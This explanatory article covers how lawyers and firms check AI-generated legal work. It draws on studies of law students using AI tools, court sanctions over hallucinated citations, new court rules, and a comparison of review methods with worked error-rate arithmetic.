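The reviewer in the second row is more careful than the one in the first but leaves more than twice as many errors uncorrected. Even a reviewer who checked perfectly would leave all 80 missed clauses, because the reviewer never opens those contracts to look for them.

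A second reviewer who also catches 80% of errors would cut the remaining 40 to 8 if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. They usually aren't, since both can miss a clause under a misleading heading.

The firm also has to find out what share its reviewers catch. One way is to put known wrong answers into the pile and count how many come back corrected. Another is to have two lawyers check the same answers separately. If lawyer A finds 40 errors, lawyer B finds 36, and 30 are on both lists, then A found 30 of B's 36, which suggests that A catches about 83%. B found 30 of A's 40, or 75%. The estimated total is

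40 × 36 / 30 = 48

Together they found 46 different errors, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find, so it underestimates how many hard-to-find ones remain.

### Experiments with people using AI

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested how AI affects the work people hand in. They gave 127 law students six assignments, including a client email, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint and a contract. According to the Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and two with Vincent AI, a legal product that searches for sources. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports the results as gains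 over work done without AI.

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, on four of six assignments | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 11 | 3 |

The hallucinations remained after the students reviewed their work. If every student finished, students used each tool on 254 assignments, so there was about one hallucination per 23 assignments with o1-preview (11 in total) and one per 85 with Vincent AI (3 in total). The gap may partly reflect chance. If the tools were equally prone to hallucinate and each error were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

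Quality improved mainly because the writing was clearer, better organised and more professional. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and accuracy improved only when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document. A draft that reads better but is no more accurate is harder to review. Neither tool improved quality on the one transactional assignment, a confidentiality agreement, so the study gives corporate lawyers reason to expect faster work but not better work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), which reports an earlier trial with GPT-4, found large gains in speed and only slight, inconsistent gains in quality.

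Lawyers also worry that people who rely on AI will understand the material too poorly to review it. Four Minnesota law professors, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, tested this in 2026 with about 100 students. According to the abstract on Centennial Man (2026), one group used AI to write a memo summarising a packet of legal materials, and the other group wrote it without AI. Both groups then answered questions about the materials and wrote a second memo applying them, all without AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI for the first memo did not reduce the students' understanding.

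In the last task, both groups used AI to revise the second memo. According to TaxProf Blog, AI tended to improve weak drafts and worsen the best ones. Some of that may come from the grading, since a draft that got a lucky high mark will tend to score lower when graded again, even without AI revision. Nobody revised without AI for comparison. Still, a good lawyer should be wary of letting a system rewrite a finished draft.

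*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than these experiments to directly measuring how well people catch a system's mistakes. A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond, but in California a company collecting a debt it has bought must still meet a list of requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that decides whether a case file meets each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned half the reviews to students with the assistant and half to students without it. Each student reviewed 12 files, averaging about 55 pages, with ten minutes per file.

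Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. When the published results for each requirement are added up, students missed 22 of 89 defects (25%) without the assistant and 14 (16%) with it. The software counted anything unfinished after ten minutes as satisfactory, so some of the misses may be from reviewers who ran out of time.

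The assistant was wrong on between 2% and 13% of files, depending on the requirement. The students caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. The researchers describe the share caught in words only as "most", so the 80% in the calculation above is an assumption. Practising lawyers could do better than students new to the task, or worse if they have less time.

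The time reviewers have matters a great deal, and attorneys at the Los Angeles court that supplied the files spend about four minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and another 10% called for a smaller award. People working without AI missed those errors, so a firm can't count on lawyer review to catch everything either.

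The assistant's highlighted quotations probably explain much of its benefit, because checking a passage is quicker than finding it. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In *Law or Flaw* (Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek, 2026), undergraduates received either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, and those with the summary could not answer questions about the case correctly or fully. A reviewer who reads only the summary has the same difficulty.

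### Failed reviews in court

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

The quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools. Delay could also explain part of the fall, since courts often rule months after a filing. Newer models have not always been better. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight versions of ChatGPT on the same 92 drafting requests. About 25% of the earliest version's citations were false. The rate was 1.2% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but 6.6% for GPT-5.1, released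 in late 2025. Later models may have improved again.

The database can't provide an error rate. It includes a case only if an error reaches a court, someone notices it and a judge writes about it. According to its scope note, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. If there were 100,000, the 800 cases involving lawyers would be one in 125, and if there were ten million, they would be one in 12,500. The count also favours errors that are easy to spot and leaves out nearly all contract work, which judges don't read unless the parties have a dispute.

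Individual cases are more useful because they show where a review broke down. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the Sixth Circuit (2026) considered two briefs that a court-appointed lawyer had drafted with AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Westlaw's AI product. The briefs cited real cases, but with false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left the checking to his staff, and the court held that this fell short of his obligations, as LLRX reports. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). So lawyers can't assume that a product from a major legal publisher has checked their work.

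A correction can leave some of the errors in place. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), decided by Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants had complained that the other side's brief contained invented quotations, and the lawyer who signed it filed a correction. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the correction only removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. An invented quotation is usually a sign that the model was guessing what the case held, so the lawyer needed to read the cases.

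Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* adds that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. He gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check, then filed the brief without verifying them himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its safeguards, even though they had not kept errors out of the brief. Williams describes a similar failure in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where a lawyer filed hallucinations despite a firm's written policy requiring independent verification.

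In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing legal authorities invented by AI. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The judge did not fine the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

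In all these cases, more than one person could have caught the errors. A second reviewer who signs off assuming that a colleague has already checked the work does not reduce the errors left in it.

### Professional duties

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) requires lawyers to understand a system's capabilities and limits. It allows less checking after successful tests, and the amount needed depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers must also supervise non-lawyers who help them, a duty the lawyer in *Farris* failed to meet.

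Courts added more specific rules in 2026. New York's rule, in force since June, allows AI in filings and includes a model rule that judges may adopt. If a judge adopts the model rule, anyone filing a document must review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing the document certifies this review. Florida now requires anyone who signs a filing to verify that its authorities "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

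Judges also expect candour after a mistake. In July 2026, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited two non-existent opinions and contained at least five invented quotations. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) reports that the lawyer, when ordered to explain, said only that the material hadn't come from "a verified review of the cited opinions". The court made him liable for some of the other side's legal fees and referred him to its conduct committee.

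The new rules focus on what is in a filing, especially false authorities. They address omissions much less, and they don't cover a due diligence memo or a contract that no court will see. The general duties of competence and supervision cover that work but don't specify how much checking is enough. Williams argues that lawyers can't match their checking to a system's weak points without published evidence on how often it fails at each task and how often reviewers notice the failures. A firm's own tests can supply some of that evidence for the work it does most.

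### What each check catches

| Check | Finds | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up each citation or quotation | Invented cases and contract text that doesn't exist | Real sources that don't support the point, and omissions |
| Citator | Overruled cases | Misread cases |
| AI citation checker | Most invented cases and many misdescribed ones | Wrong page numbers, and authorities the brief should have cited |
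| Second model | Errors one model makes by chance | Errors that both models make |
| Reading a random sample | Repeated errors | One-off errors outside the sample |
| Reading every document | Errors of every kind, including omissions | Whatever a hurried reader overlooks |

Lookups take little enough effort to run on all of the system's output. The Free Law Project's tool for developers compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. For contracts, a program can check that each passage the system quotes appears word for word in the document, as the Los Angeles assistant did before showing a quotation to a reviewer. This check removes invented clauses, but the system can still explain a genuine quotation incorrectly.

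AI citation checkers go further by reading the cited case. *Who Checks the Citations?* planted errors in extracts from old appeal briefs and added some real AI mistakes. An agent using GPT-5 found 84% of the false passages, including 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed holdings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Only 41% of its flags were right. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, found 63% of the false passages, and 76% of its flags were right.

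Real briefs contain far fewer errors than the test, in which about a quarter of the citations were false. If Claude Code's error rates stayed the same on 1,000 citations, 10 of them false, it would flag very roughly 6 of the false ones and 63 sound ones. Checking 69 citations by hand is much quicker than checking 1,000, but about four false ones would go unflagged. A lawyer filing the brief can't accept that, so the tool is best used before a full check, to find the worst problems early.

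Some false alarms come from gaps in free databases. The test included 132 correct citations that couldn't be found on CourtListener. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two-thirds. A missing entry doesn't prove that a case is fake, but it is a reason to check other sources.

A second model can recheck "no clause" answers, which people rarely recheck themselves. If the models disagree, a lawyer reads the contract. If they agree, the answer is somewhat safer to rely on, but both models could still be wrong. All six models in Arbel and Hoffman's test got the same five contracts wrong.

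Reading a random sample removes few errors directly. In the example with 4,000 answers, a lawyer who rereads 300 of the 3,000 "no clause" answers should find about 8 of the 80 missed clauses. But if several of the 8 come from the same supplier's form, the lawyer can check every contract on that form and may find many more. Regular samples can also reveal that an update has made the system worse. Even if the lawyer finds no errors in a sample of 300, there could still be up to 30 missed clauses among the 3,000 answers.

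Rereading everything is the only check that can find every kind of error, but it takes up most of the time the system saved. It makes sense for terms where missing one would do more harm than spending that time. For those terms, the lawyer should probably answer the question before seeing the system's answer, because a reader who has just seen "no clause" may search less carefully.

A firm can combine these checks according to how much harm an error would do. Suppose the question on change of control matters much more than the other three, and accounts for 750 of the "no clause" answers and 20 of the 80 misses. The firm checks all 1,000 reported clauses and catches 95% of the errors there, leaving 6. It reads all 750 contracts with a "no" on change of control and catches 90% of the misses, leaving 2. It then checks a sample of 300 from the other 2,250 "no" answers, which include 60 misses,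 and finds 8, leaving 52.

This review misses 60 errors in all, compared with 40 for the reviewer who checked every answer and caught 80% of the errors. But the firm has checked only 2,050 answers instead of 4,000 and missed 2 change-of-control clauses instead of 4, so this is the better review for a buyer worried about losing its main supplier.
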